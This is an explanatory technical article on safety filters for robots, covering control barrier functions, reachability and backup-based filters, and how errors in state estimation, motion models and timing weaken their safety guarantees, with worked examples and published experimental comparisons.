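# How safety filters for robots depend on state estimation and perception

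## What a safety filter does and what its guarantee assumes

A safety filter is software between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each command before the motors carry it out, passes safe commands on unchanged, and replaces unsafe ones, usually with the nearest safe command. The controller, which engineers call the nominal controller, pursues the task, such as steering a cart to a loading bay or moving a gripper to a cup. The filter accounts for the task only by changing the controller's commands as little as it can.

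The nominal controller is now often a learned policy, such as a neural network trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or a diffusion policy, which generates movements by a learned denoising process. Such methods often come without a formal guarantee of safety, as *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes. Testing is a poor substitute for a guarantee. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026), a survey that examines filters against industrial safety standards, cites estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of miles of testing to reach the usual acceptance rates. With a filter, engineers can leave the large, opaque policy unchanged and prove properties of the small layer underneath it.

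A safety filter's guarantee is a theorem that holds under assumptions. Several of these concern information about where the robot is, how it moves, and what is around it.

### The state and the safe set

The state, written x, is the list of quantities that determine what happens next. For a wheeled robot these might be position, heading, speed and turning rate. The robot's software has only a state estimate, written x̂, which it computes from sensors such as wheel sensors, cameras and laser scanners.

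A state can be unsafe even when the robot is touching nothing, because a collision may already be unavoidable. Hess and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². At 6 m/s it needs 3.6 m to stop, so it cannot avoid hitting an obstacle 2 m away. Derajić (2026) explains in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that whether a safe continuation exists depends not only on distance but also on the robot's dynamics, the limits of its actuators, the range of its sensors and the motion of the obstacles.

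The safe set therefore contains only states from which the robot can keep avoiding harm. Control theorists usually describe it with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the braking vehicle, at distance d from the obstacle and moving towards it at speed v, a suitable choice is h = d − v²/(2·5), the distance left after an emergency stop.

A set is forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. Checking this directly would mean examining every possible future, but by Nagumo's theorem, a classical result on differential equations, it is enough to check the boundary. For a reasonably smooth h, the set is forward invariant exactly when h is never decreasing at a state where h = 0.

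### The barrier condition and the nearest permitted command

One of the most common ways to build a filter on this theorem is a control barrier function (CBF). Barrier functions began as a tool for verifying systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) describes their extension to systems with a control input and their use inside a small optimisation problem. Suppose the robot moves according to

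dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the command, f(x) is how the state changes when the command is zero, and g(x) is the effect of the command on the state. The filter then permits a command only if

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. Its first term, L_f h, is the slope of h multiplied by f, and is the part of the change that doesn't depend on the command. L_g h is the slope of h multiplied by g, and gives the change in h per unit of command. On the right, α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, most simply α(h) = γh for a positive number γ. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where h is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it, which is Nagumo's condition again. With the linear choice, dh/dt ≥ −γh implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so h never reaches zero if it starts positive.

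Usually many commands satisfy the condition. The filter picks among them by solving, at every control step,

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over u in U, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here u_nom is the nominal controller's command, U is the set of commands that the motors can execute, and ‖u − u_nom‖ is the distance between u and u_nom. The objective is quadratic in u and the condition is linear in u, so if the limits in U are also linear, this is a quadratic program, which a robot's computer can solve in real time. The condition divides the space of commands with a flat boundary. The filter leaves u_nom unchanged if it lies on the permitted side, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command on the boundary that the motors can execute.

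All this requires a suitable h. A function is a CBF only if, at every state in the set, some command in U satisfies the condition. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) say in their tutorial, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, that building a controller from a CBF is straightforward but finding the CBF is much harder, since no formula works for every robot.

### Reachability, prediction and backup manoeuvres

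Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set. It starts from a function l(x), typically the distance to the nearest forbidden state, counted as negative once the robot is in one. The value V(x) is the smallest l the robot will meet from x onward if it steers as well as possible. The safe set is all the states where V is zero or more, since from these the robot can avoid every forbidden state. The matching filter leaves the nominal controller alone while V is positive and at the boundary switches to the command that raises V fastest. No valid filter intervenes less, although the switching can make the robot jitter. Computing V is demanding because software normally does it on a grid over all states. For a car model with five state variables, Wang and colleagues used a grid of about 159 million points, and they put the practical limit at around six variables. Derajić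 adds that a robot cannot repeat the calculation online for each new scene, and so trains neural networks on solutions computed beforehand.

Instead of computing the safe set in advance, a predictive safety filter searches at each step for a short sequence of commands that begins as close as possible to the nominal command, respects every limit along the way, and ends in a small terminal set where safety is easy to prove. It executes the first command and then searches again. Hess and colleagues use "short of the obstacle and no longer moving forward" as the terminal set for their vehicle, with a horizon of 30 steps of 0.05 s. The vehicle can slow by 7.5 m/s in those 1.5 s, so the filter works at any speed up to 7.5 m/s, and in their simulation it behaved almost exactly like the least intrusive filter. For robots with nonlinear dynamics, the search is harder to compute than the barrier method's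 quadratic program, and its worst-case running time is difficult to bound.

Other filters rely on a backup policy, a prepared manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. Kim and colleagues compare three such designs. Model predictive shielding simulates the nominal controller for one control interval, followed by the backup policy. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in the terminal set, the robot follows the nominal controller for that interval. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. Gatekeeper searches for the latest moment at which switching to the backup policy would still work. The backup CBF uses the manoeuvre only to define a safe set, then applies the quadratic program to that set. Braking to a stop is not always possible. The car in Wang and colleagues' tutorial has a minimum speed, so its backup policy slows almost to that speed while veering away from the edge of the track.

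The methods differ in how early they act. If the vehicle is 8 m from the obstacle and moving at 6 m/s, a switching filter waits until 3.6 m remain and then brakes at full force. By Hess and colleagues' formula, their barrier filter with γ = 2 per second begins braking when 6.6 m remain and slows the vehicle more gently. All these calculations use the true state x, but software on a real robot has to use the estimate x̂ instead.

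### An estimate that reads 0.4 m short

A minimal example shows what that substitution can do. A robot moves along a rail, and its command is its velocity, so dx/dt = u. It must stay at x ≤ 2 m. Take h = 2 − x. Then L_f h = 0 and L_g h = −1, and the barrier condition with the linear choice of α becomes −u ≥ −γ(2 − x), or u ≤ γ(2 − x). The filter has only the estimate, so what it actually enforces is

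u ≤ γ(2 − x̂).

If x̂ is correct and the nominal controller keeps commanding forward motion, the robot slows as it nears the line and settles at 2 m. If the estimate is 0.4 m too low, so that x̂ = x − 0.4, the enforced limit becomes u ≤ γ(2.4 − x) and the robot settles at 2.4 m. The table shows the robot's motion in this second case, with γ = 1 per second and a nominal command of 1 m/s.

| True position (m) | Estimate (m) | Margin the filter computes (m) | True margin (m) | Speed the filter passes (m/s) |
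|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

The robot crosses the line at 0.4 m/s. The computed margin is never negative and every command satisfies the condition, so the filter reports no violation and an engineer reading its log would see nothing wrong. Tuning γ does not prevent the crossing, because the robot stops where 2 − x̂ = 0 for any γ, and a larger γ only makes it cross the line faster. The filter needs an allowance for the error, which here would mean enforcing u ≤ γ(1.6 − x̂).

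The same failure occurs on less artificial machines. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a Segway with exactly this error, x̂ = x − 0.4 m, and a desired speed of 1 m/s. With a filter that made no allowance for the error, the true position left the safe set after 3 seconds. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, ran a standard CBF filter on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, which hit an obstacle because its onboard position estimate had drifted. Both groups were presenting a remedy and had reason to choose conditions in which the ordinary filter fails, so these results show that the failure is real but not how common it is.

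### The guarantee as an argument

Written out as an argument, the guarantee has five premises:

1. The true state lies where the filter places it, either at the estimate or within whatever error bound the designers allowed around it.
2. The model of the robot's motion is accurate to within the designers' allowance for disturbances and modelling error.
3. The filter's picture of the surroundings includes every hazard, and each hazard moves as the filter's model of it predicts.
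4. At every state in the safe set, some command that the motors can execute keeps the robot in the set.
5. The robot computes that command and carries it out in time.

It follows that a robot which starts in the safe set never leaves it.

Premise 1 is the one that fails in the rail example. Cosner and colleagues call perfect knowledge of the state an often unrealistic assumption, and Rober and colleagues observe that most safety filters rely on it anyway. In their survey, Hess and colleagues also assume that the state is perfectly measured and the harmful states are exactly known, so that they can study disturbances in isolation.

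Premise 2 fails if the braking vehicle is on a wet floor where it can slow by only 3 m/s². The switching filter still waits until 3.6 m remain, because its model uses the original braking figure, and the vehicle reaches the obstacle at about 3.8 m/s. A designer can plan for the wet floor by computing the safe set for the weakest braking expected. The guarantee then holds only on floors where the vehicle can brake at least that hard.

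Premise 3 depends on perception and on what the engineers decided to look for. Hess and colleagues note that a robot generally learns of obstacles only while it is operating, that something may temporarily block its sensors' view, and that the filter does not determine the list of hazards. If no sensor has detected a person, h does not account for that person.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because a formula for h looks complete whether or not the premise holds. If h is simply the distance to the obstacle, a braking vehicle will have states with h > 0 from which it cannot stop in time. Wang and colleagues met a subtler version of this problem when they built a barrier for their car by a standard method that ignores the motors' limits, and the resulting "safe" set included many states that were not safe. While the robot is running, the failure can show up as a quadratic program with no solution,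 which *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) traces to conflicts between the safety condition and the actuators' limits. Premise 4 is also the only one of the five that can be settled mathematically, given the model, while the others require measurements of the particular robot and the place where it operates.

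Premise 5 covers delay. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists control deadlines and fresh state estimates among the conditions for effective filtering. At 6 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second between sensing and braking carries the vehicle 0.6 m further, and it hits the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s. The theorem also assumes that the command changes continuously, but a computer holds each command until the next update. On the rail, with γ = 5 per second, a robot 0.2 m from the line may move at 1 m/s. If the filter holds that command for a quarter of a second, the robot ends up 5 cm over the line, even with a perfect state estimate.

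The proof is correct despite these failures. Under the theorem, the robot stays in the safe set if the premises hold. The premises are false on the wet floor and beside the undetected person, so the theorem is still true but guarantees nothing there. The robot may still be safe. If the estimate on the rail had been 0.4 m too high, the robot would have stopped safely at 1.6 m, but only because of the direction of the error.

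The proof also doesn't show how severe a violation can be when the estimate is wrong. On the rail, the overshoot equals the error. A small error can do more damage with the braking vehicle, where a speed estimate that is 10 per cent too low makes the switching filter brake at 2.9 m instead of 3.6 m, and the vehicle collides at about 2.6 m/s. Finding the overshoot or the collision speed requires analysing the specific system with the specific error. On the rail, the filter's own margin gives no warning, because it is calculated from the same faulty estimate.

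Hess and colleagues describe this in terms of industrial risk assessment, where one factor in the overall risk is the probability that nobody and nothing can control a dangerous event once it has begun. In theory, a safety filter reduces that probability to zero, provided that the relevant sets of states, commands and disturbances are fully known and accurately measured. They call this an idealisation and claim only that a filter can reduce the probability in practice. Adding allowances for error narrows the gap between the ideal and practice, but the guarantee still depends on an assumption that can be false. A filter built to tolerate 0.4 m of error does not need a perfect estimate, but it does need the error never to exceed 0.4 m.

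## Errors in the estimated state that have a known bound

Suppose an engineer can show that the estimate is always within a known distance ε of the true state, so that ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε. On the rail, moving the line back by ε is enough to repair the filter. Robots with more state variables need more than a shifted line, because with a wrong estimate the filter can miscalculate how close the robot is to danger, how fast it is drifting toward it, and which commands lead away from it.

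### From an error bound to a margin

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, introduced the measurement-robust control barrier function, or MR-CBF. The derivation starts from the condition that ought to hold at the true state:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The filter can evaluate the left side only at x̂, so the designer has to work out how much lower it might be at x. Lipschitz constants supply the answer. A function's Lipschitz constant is, roughly, its steepest slope anywhere. If the constant is K, the function's value changes by at most Kε over a distance ε. Let K_f, K_α and K_g be the constants of L_f h, α(h) and L_g h. Then, for any true state within ε of the estimate,

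- L_f h(x) is at least L_f h(x̂) − K_f ε,
- α(h(x)) is at least α(h(x̂)) − K_α ε,
- L_g h(x) u is at least L_g h(x̂) u − K_g ε‖u‖.

The last loss grows with the size of the command because the command multiplies L_g h. Adding the three lines shows that the left side of the condition can be lower at x than at x̂ by at most a + b‖u‖, where a = (K_f + K_α)ε and b = K_g ε. The filter therefore enforces

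L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂) u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ a + b‖u‖.

Any command that passes this test also satisfies the original condition at the true state, wherever within ε that state lies.

On the rail, L_f h and L_g h are constant, so K_f and K_g are zero. The remaining function, γ(2 − x), has a slope of magnitude γ, which gives a = 0.4γ and b = 0. The condition becomes u ≤ γ(1.6 − x̂), the same shifted line as before.

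When b is not zero, the boundary between permitted and forbidden commands is curved instead of flat. Finding the nearest permitted command is then a second-order cone program, a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can solve in real time.

Sometimes no command passes the test. Each extra unit of command raises the left side by at most ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ and the right side by b. If b exceeds ‖L_g h(x̂)‖, every nonzero command makes the test harder to pass, so a command can pass only if u = 0 does.

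This can happen early, for example with a round pillar of radius 0.25 m. If the robot's command is its velocity in the plane and h is the distance to the pillar's surface, L_g h is a unit vector pointing away from the pillar. Its direction changes fastest at the surface, where its Lipschitz constant is 1/0.25 = 4 per metre. With ε = 0.3 m, b is 1.2. When the estimate puts the robot exactly 0.3 m from the surface, the filter only allows it to stand still. It rejects even driving straight away from the pillar, which would be safe from every position the robot could be in. The filter applies the Lipschitz constant from the worst place in the safe set everywhere.

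Sometimes no command satisfies the condition, so engineers often add a slack variable that lets the solver violate it at a heavy penalty. The solver then always returns a command, but the theorem does not cover commands that use the slack. Dean and colleagues also assume that each measurement corresponds to only one state. A camera in a building with two identical corridors would violate that assumption.

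### The Segway test of 2021

Cosner and colleagues ran the first hardware experiment with MR-CBFs. They drove a modified Segway at 1 m/s towards a wall of boxes. The safe set was all positions up to 2 m. The position estimate came from a camera that tracks its own motion. They set the error bound ε to 0.4 m after comparing such estimates with motion-capture measurements.

A Segway has to tip backwards before it can brake, and its wheels roll forward as it tips, so distance to the line alone is not a valid barrier function. The researchers used a backup policy that brings the machine upright and balances it, simulated that manoeuvre one second ahead, and applied the measurement-robust margin to points along the simulated path. The onboard computer solved the resulting cone program 250 times a second.

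With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed inside the safe set for the whole run, but the true position left it after 6.7 seconds. With the margin added, both positions stayed inside.

The experiment departs from the theorem in two ways. The researchers estimated some of the Lipschitz constants by sampling states in simulation and taking the steepest slope they found, which can underestimate the true constants but not overestimate them. They also applied the error bound only to position and treated speed, tilt and tilt rate as accurate, reasoning that the wheel sensors and inertial unit measured these well. The run convincingly illustrates the failure and the remedy, but it covers only one manoeuvre with one error bound.

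### Treating a wrong state as a wrong command

Building an MR-CBF requires a value for the error bound ε. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) removes that requirement with the robust control barrier function (R-CBF). The filter would compute the command k(x) from the true state x, but the robot receives k(x̂), computed from the estimate x̂. The difference acts on the robot like a motor fault, so a filter that tolerates motor faults up to a certain size also tolerates state errors that change the command by no more than that amount.

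The R-CBF condition is

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂) u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ γ₁‖L_g h(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖L_g h(x̂)‖²,

with two positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂ that the designer chooses. A command error of size D can lower the rate of change of h by at most D‖L_g h‖. If D is no more than γ₁, the first term covers it completely and the robot stays in the original safe set. If D is larger, the second term limits the damage, and the robot stays in a somewhat larger set, the states where α(h) ≥ −(D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). Earlier filters used only one of the two terms. With the squared term alone, the guarantee covers only an enlarged set, however small the error. With the first term alone, nothing holds once D passes γ₁.

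On the rail with γ = 1, an estimate that is 0.4 m short makes the command up to 0.4 m/s too fast, so D = 0.4. If the designer chooses γ₁ = 0.2 and γ₂ = 0.1, the formula gives an enlarged set that extends 0.2²/0.4 = 0.1 m past the line, which matches the robot's actual stopping point of 2.1 m.

The margin is zero wherever the command has no effect on h, so it never adds a requirement that the motors can't influence. An R-CBF therefore exists whenever an ordinary CBF does, as long as the motors have no limits. The designer still needs ε to know whether the robot on the rail is guaranteed to respect a limit of 2 m, 2.1 m or 2.3 m.

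A designer also cannot simply choose very large margins. Large values of γ₁ and γ₂ make the filter's command more sensitive to the estimate, so the same state error produces a larger command error, which can reduce the state error the filter tolerates. Large values also reduce performance. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a corridor 2 m wide, with errors that always placed the estimate further inside the safe set than the robot was. With an ordinary CBF, the robot left the corridor at an error level of 0.1. With an R-CBF using γ₁ = γ₂ = 2, it stayed inside at that level, but it kept to the middle of the corridor and did not follow its path.

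*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) presents R-CBF-QP, a method that varies the two margins as the robot moves. At each step, the software samples states within the current error bound, 100 of them in the simulations, and computes the filter's command for each. It uses the largest difference between these commands and the command at the estimated state as a value for D. It then searches a grid of γ₁ and γ₂ values for the pair that enlarges the safe set least. On the robot's own computer, this took about 13 of the 20 milliseconds available. Because the software checks only a sample of the possible states, it can miss the worst one.

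In a hardware test of the method, a tracked robot had to weave around two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. With both margins set to zero, the robot fell off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. Fixed margins kept it safe but made it brake early and swing wide. A third variant shrank the margins with distance from the boundary, without accounting for the current size of the error. It was safe in simulation, where the error bound stayed constant, but broke the safety constraint on the real robot, where the bound changed over time. The adaptive version stayed safe and scored 16.6 seconds on a measure of how long the robot deviated from its reference path, compared with 35.8 seconds for fixed margins.

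### One command for every possible state

MR-CBF, R-CBF and R-CBF-QP are point-based, meaning they evaluate the condition at the estimated state and add a margin. A set-based filter instead requires a command that satisfies the original condition, without a margin, at every state within the error bound. This is exactly what is needed for safety when only the bound is known, but it places infinitely many conditions on one command.

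Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, found a way to compute it, now known as the Duality CBF. For a possible state s, write

c(s) = L_f h(s) + α(h(s))

for the part of the condition that doesn't depend on the command. The condition at s is then L_g h(s) u + c(s) ≥ 0, and s matters only through the pair of values L_g h(s) and c(s). All the possible states together give a cloud of such pairs. Filling in the cloud to the smallest convex shape that contains it doesn't forbid any further commands, because a command that satisfies two pairs also satisfies every mixture of them. If the filled-in shape has flat faces, a standard result on linear programs (duality) replaces the infinitely many conditions with a few extra variables, and the filter is a quadratic program again. For clouds of other shapes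 the designer has to enclose them in one with flat faces, or in an ellipsoid, which adds some caution.

Tan and colleagues show what this gains with a one-variable system,

dx/dt = x(x − 1.05)(x + 1.05) + (1 − x²)u,

whose safe set is given by h = 1 − x². The estimate is 1 and the true state lies anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05. At the estimate the command has no effect on h, so no command can make up for the MR-CBF's margin, and the MR-CBF has no solution. Taking the worst value of L_g h and the worst value of c separately gives no solution either. Yet u = 2 is safe for every possible state. At x = 0.95 this command lowers the left side of the condition by 0.37, but the state has 0.46 to spare. At x = 1.05 the state is 0.10 short, but there the command adds 0.43. The two worst values belong to different states, so they never occur together, and a filter that keeps each pair intact can exploit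 this.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, applied the set-based idea to robots whose state estimate comes from a neural network, including cases where an attacker alters the camera image. The method has three parts:

- Given a limit on how far the attacker can change each pixel, verification software computes, while the robot runs, the range of estimates that the network could have produced from the unaltered image.
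- The designers widen that range by the network's ordinary error, which they measure after training. The result is a box that contains the true state.
- A reachability calculation done in advance gives the value V of every state. The filter passes the nominal command if V stays at zero or above for every state in the box and every disturbance. Otherwise it picks the command with the best worst case.

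The test case for GUARDIAN was a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, steered by a network that took images of 8 by 16 pixels as input. Altered images drove the aircraft off the runway when it had no filter, but it stayed on with GUARDIAN. Each step took about 0.03 of the 0.1 seconds available. The proof assumes that the robot has a single control input and that, near the boundary of the safe set, one direction of control is safe for every state in the box of possible states. Taxiing meets both assumptions, because steering is the only input and an aircraft near the left edge of the runway should steer right whatever its exact position.

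A set-based rule, which requires a command to be good for every position within the error bound, can keep a robot from steering round an obstacle. Suppose a pillar stands straight ahead, and the error bound is wide enough that the robot may be slightly left or slightly right of the line through the pillar's centre. If it is on the left, moving left gains clearance and moving right loses it. If it is on the right, the reverse holds. The rule therefore rules out both sideways moves, and the only commands that help in both cases are slowing down and backing off. The robot loses time in front of the pillar, or stops there for good, although passing on either side might have been safe.

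Point-based filters avoid this problem because they use the single estimate, which nearly always lies on one side or the other. But their margin only approximates the effects it has to cover, so it can be too small when the error is large, and then the robot hits the pillar.

### Splitting the condition in two

Rober and colleagues, in the August 2026 paper that also describes the Go2 tests, combined the two approaches. Their drift-measurement-robust CBF, or DMR-CBF, takes the worst case over all possible states for c, but evaluates L_g h only at the estimate. With c_min for the lowest value of c within the error bound, the filter enforces

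c_min + L_g h(x̂) u ≥ 0.

To see what this leaves uncovered, split the quantity that must be non-negative at the true state into three parts:

c(x) + L_g h(x) u = [c_min + L_g h(x̂) u] + [c(x) − c_min] + [L_g h(x) − L_g h(x̂)] u.

The filter keeps the first bracket at zero or above, and the second can't be negative because c_min is the lowest value. Only the last term, which measures how much the effect of the command differs between the true state and the estimate, can therefore cause a violation. At the pillar, that term turns negative when the estimate is on the left, the robot is actually on the right, and the filter sends it left. The first two brackets must then be large enough to offset it.

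The software can check whether there is enough. Once it has a command u, it computes the most that the last term could lose over all possible states:

G(u) = L_g h(x̂) u − (the lowest value of L_g h(s) u within the error bound).

If the first bracket is at least G(u), the condition holds at the true state and the command is certified as safe. If the check fails, the command may still be safe, but this argument can't prove it. The check comes after the filter has chosen a command, so a designer can't know beforehand that every command will pass. The paper doesn't report how often commands passed the check in the tests.

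On the rail, L_g h is the same everywhere, so the last term is always zero and the MR-CBF, the Duality CBF and the DMR-CBF all enforce u ≤ γ(1.6 − x̂). The methods differ only on robots where the effect of a command depends on the uncertain state.

The same paper adds a learned version, the neural measurement-robust CBF (NMR-CBF), in which a small neural network takes the estimate and the error bound and returns a margin, replacing the search for c_min. The network is first trained to reproduce the DMR-CBF's margins. It is then trained further in simulation, with penalties for letting the true state come too close to the obstacle, for changing the nominal command, and for large margins. This second stage lets the margin shrink where the simulated runs showed it was larger than necessary. It also removes the formal guarantee, because the network can return too small a margin, particularly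 for states unlike those in training.

### The August 2026 comparison

Rober and colleagues compared these filters in simulation on a simple planar robot and a quadrotor with twelve state variables. Each robot had to reach a goal on the far side of an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times from random starting positions. In each run, the state estimate had a constant bias drawn at random from within the error bound. The parameter ε set the size of this bound; for the planar robot, ε was the largest position error along each axis, in metres. A run that neither collided nor reached the goal within 20 seconds counted as a timeout.

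In the planar test the set-based filters hesitated in front of the obstacle as expected. The Duality CBF took a long time to get round it, and GUARDIAN, working outside its assumptions, both timed out often and allowed collisions. The R-CBF-QP had no collisions up to ε = 0.2 and began to fail at 0.3. Only the DMR-CBF and NMR-CBF had no collisions at any level up to 0.5 without being very slow. The quadrotor results were:

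| Filter | Collisions, ε = 0.1 (%) | Collisions, ε = 0.3 (%) | Timeouts, ε = 0.1 / 0.3 (%) | Time to goal, ε = 0.3 (s) | Computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100.0 | 81.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.33 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary CBF | 0.1 | 17.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.50 | 0.47 |
| R-CBF, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.51 | 0.51 |
| R-CBF, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.54 | 0.59 |
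| R-CBF-QP | 0.0 | 15.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.51 | 0.54 |
| Duality CBF | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 / 2.0 | 4.68 | 45.28 |
| DMR-CBF | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.58 | 2.27 |
| NMR-CBF | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.56 | 0.57 |

The Duality CBF never collided here either. It took about a tenth of a second longer to reach the goal and timed out in 2 or 3 per cent of runs, so indecision hindered the quadrotor much less than it did the planar robot. Its main drawback was that each step took 45 milliseconds to compute, so the filter can update the command only about 22 times a second, which is slow for a quadrotor. GUARDIAN is missing from the table because its reachability calculation is impractical with twelve variables.

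I trust the ranking of the point-based filters less, because the comparison tests the R-CBF at only two fixed values of γ and omits the MR-CBF. The R-CBF-QP ran almost as fast as an ordinary CBF, whereas the grid search by Daş and colleagues took 13 milliseconds on a robot with fewer variables. This suggests that the version in the comparison tuned its margins more coarsely. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs implies a collision rate below about 0.3 per cent for errors drawn at random, but it does not guarantee safety under the worst error within the bound, which the theorems address and random draws will seldom hit.

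The researchers compared the NMR-CBF with an ordinary CBF on the four-legged Go2 robot, running ten trials of each. The robot had to pass two obstacles using only its own odometry, which had underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18 per cent in earlier test runs. The researchers also shifted its position estimate 15 cm to the right. They counted a collision if the robot's true centre, tracked by motion capture, entered a keep-out zone around an obstacle. The ordinary CBF avoided collisions in 7 of 10 trials and the NMR-CBF in all 10.

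The counts alone are weak evidence. If three of the twenty runs had been bound to fail under either filter, chance would have put all three on the ordinary filter's side about one time in ten. The recorded paths are stronger evidence because they show how the errors led to the collisions. When the robot started from the left, it hit the first obstacle because the sideways shift put its estimated position on the wrong side of that obstacle. When it started from the right, it hit the second obstacle because it had drifted well past its estimated position by the time it got there. The trials can't show whether the NMR-CBF beats other robust filters on hardware, since the ordinary CBF was the only alternative tested. The NMR-CBF also had an unusually good error bound, because the researchers had set it to cover both the shift they had added and the drift they had measured, and to grow as the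 robot travelled.

### Where the bound comes from, and what happens if it is too small

Outside the laboratory, where errors are not added deliberately, the bound has to come from another source. The Segway's 0.4 m bound was an upper limit on errors measured against motion capture, and it holds for later runs if they resemble the measured ones in lighting, speed and distance. Daş and colleagues used the 95 per cent confidence region reported by the robot's own position-tracking software. Even if the software estimates its uncertainty correctly, the true position will lie outside that region about one time in twenty, while the theorem requires it to be inside every time. GUARDIAN computes part of its bound rigorously, but that part depends on an assumed limit on the attacker, and the rest is the network's ordinary error as measured after training. Statistical methods can estimate bounds from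 such data more rigorously, and other methods widen the margin when the input looks unfamiliar.

The MR-CBF condition can also give the largest error ε that a given filter can tolerate. At each estimate x̂, this limit is the larger of ‖L_g h(x̂)‖/K_g and (L_f h(x̂) + α(h(x̂)))/(K_f + K_α). Below the first value, a command can improve the safety margin by more than the uncertainty it adds. Below the second, the robot is safe with no command. For the 0.25 m pillar, the limit is 0.25 m or the estimated distance to the surface, whichever is larger. A team building a perception system can use this limit as an accuracy target.

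If the true error exceeds ε, the MR-CBF's theorem no longer applies, and the consequences depend on the robot. On the rail, with an allowance of 0.4 m and an actual error of 0.6 m, the robot stops at 2.2 m, overshooting by only the 0.2 m of error that the designer had not allowed for. Nanayakkara and colleagues give a more serious example, using the same one-variable system as Tan and colleagues but starting it at x = 1.3, slightly outside the safe set. Beyond a certain level of error, the state grew without limit under the MR-CBF but stayed within a bounded region under the R-CBF. The MR-CBF's guarantee doesn't cover states outside the safe set, so this result reflects a difference between the two methods' guarantees rather than a flaw in the MR-CBF's proof. It is still a strong reason to prefer the R-CBF where the bound is doubtful, even though the size of the enlarged set remains unknown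 until someone measures the error.

A generous ε makes the robot more cautious on every run, even when its estimate is accurate. With an allowance of 0.4 m, the robot on the rail stops at 1.6 m when its estimate is perfect, and at 1.2 m when the estimate is 0.4 m too far. Drift makes ε harder to choose. At the Go2's worst rate of 18 per cent, drift uses up a fixed allowance of 0.4 m after about 2.2 m of travel. A fixed allowance large enough for a long journey would keep the robot from passing through a doorway at the start. A bound on drift therefore has to grow with distance travelled and shrink when the robot recognises a landmark.

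Some estimators come with a proof that their error stays within a limit, and Tan and colleagues point to these as a source of ε. These estimators predict the robot's next state from its last one and correct the prediction with each measurement, so the proof requires limits on the sensor noise and an adequate model of how the robot moves.

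## Errors in the model of the robot's motion

The vehicle on the wet floor hit the obstacle because it could not brake as hard as its model predicted, and extra weight can have the same effect. Suppose a robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s. Its designers assumed it could brake at 4 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 2²/(2·4) = 0.5 m. With a heavy load, it can brake at only 2 m/s² and needs 1.0 m. If the filter starts braking only when 0.5 m remain, the robot hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

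Because the filter has the right position and speed, the margin it computes becomes negative in this failure, which it never did with the wrong estimate on the rail. The margin is the remaining distance minus the expected stopping distance. It is zero when braking begins, −5 cm after 10 cm of braking and −25 cm at the wall. The error therefore appears in the log, but only once the robot is already braking as hard as it can.

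Extra mass, low friction, wheel slip, delays and slow motors all make the robot move differently from the model. Some act like a steady push, while the effect of others depends on the command, so the two kinds need different remedies.

### Violations that grow with the disturbance

Suppose a slope pushes the robot on the rail towards the line at d metres per second, so that dx/dt = u + d. The filter doesn't know about d. If the nominal controller keeps commanding forward motion, the filter passes u = γ(2 − x), and the robot stops where γ(2 − x) + d = 0, which is at

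x = 2 + d/γ.

With d = 0.2 m/s and γ = 1 per second, the robot stops at 2.2 m, and halving the push halves the overshoot. If d varies but never exceeds D, the robot cannot pass 2 + D/γ, because its velocity there is zero or negative.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018) generalised this behaviour in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. A set is input-to-state safe if, for every disturbance up to some size, a slightly larger set is forward invariant. The extra width must be zero without a disturbance and increase with the disturbance. If the disturbance can lower dh/dt by at most ι(D), and the filter would enforce dh/dt ≥ −γh without it, the larger set is h ≥ −ι(D)/γ. On the rail, ι(D) is D. Engineers had previously added a buffer to their margins without a theory of how large it should be.

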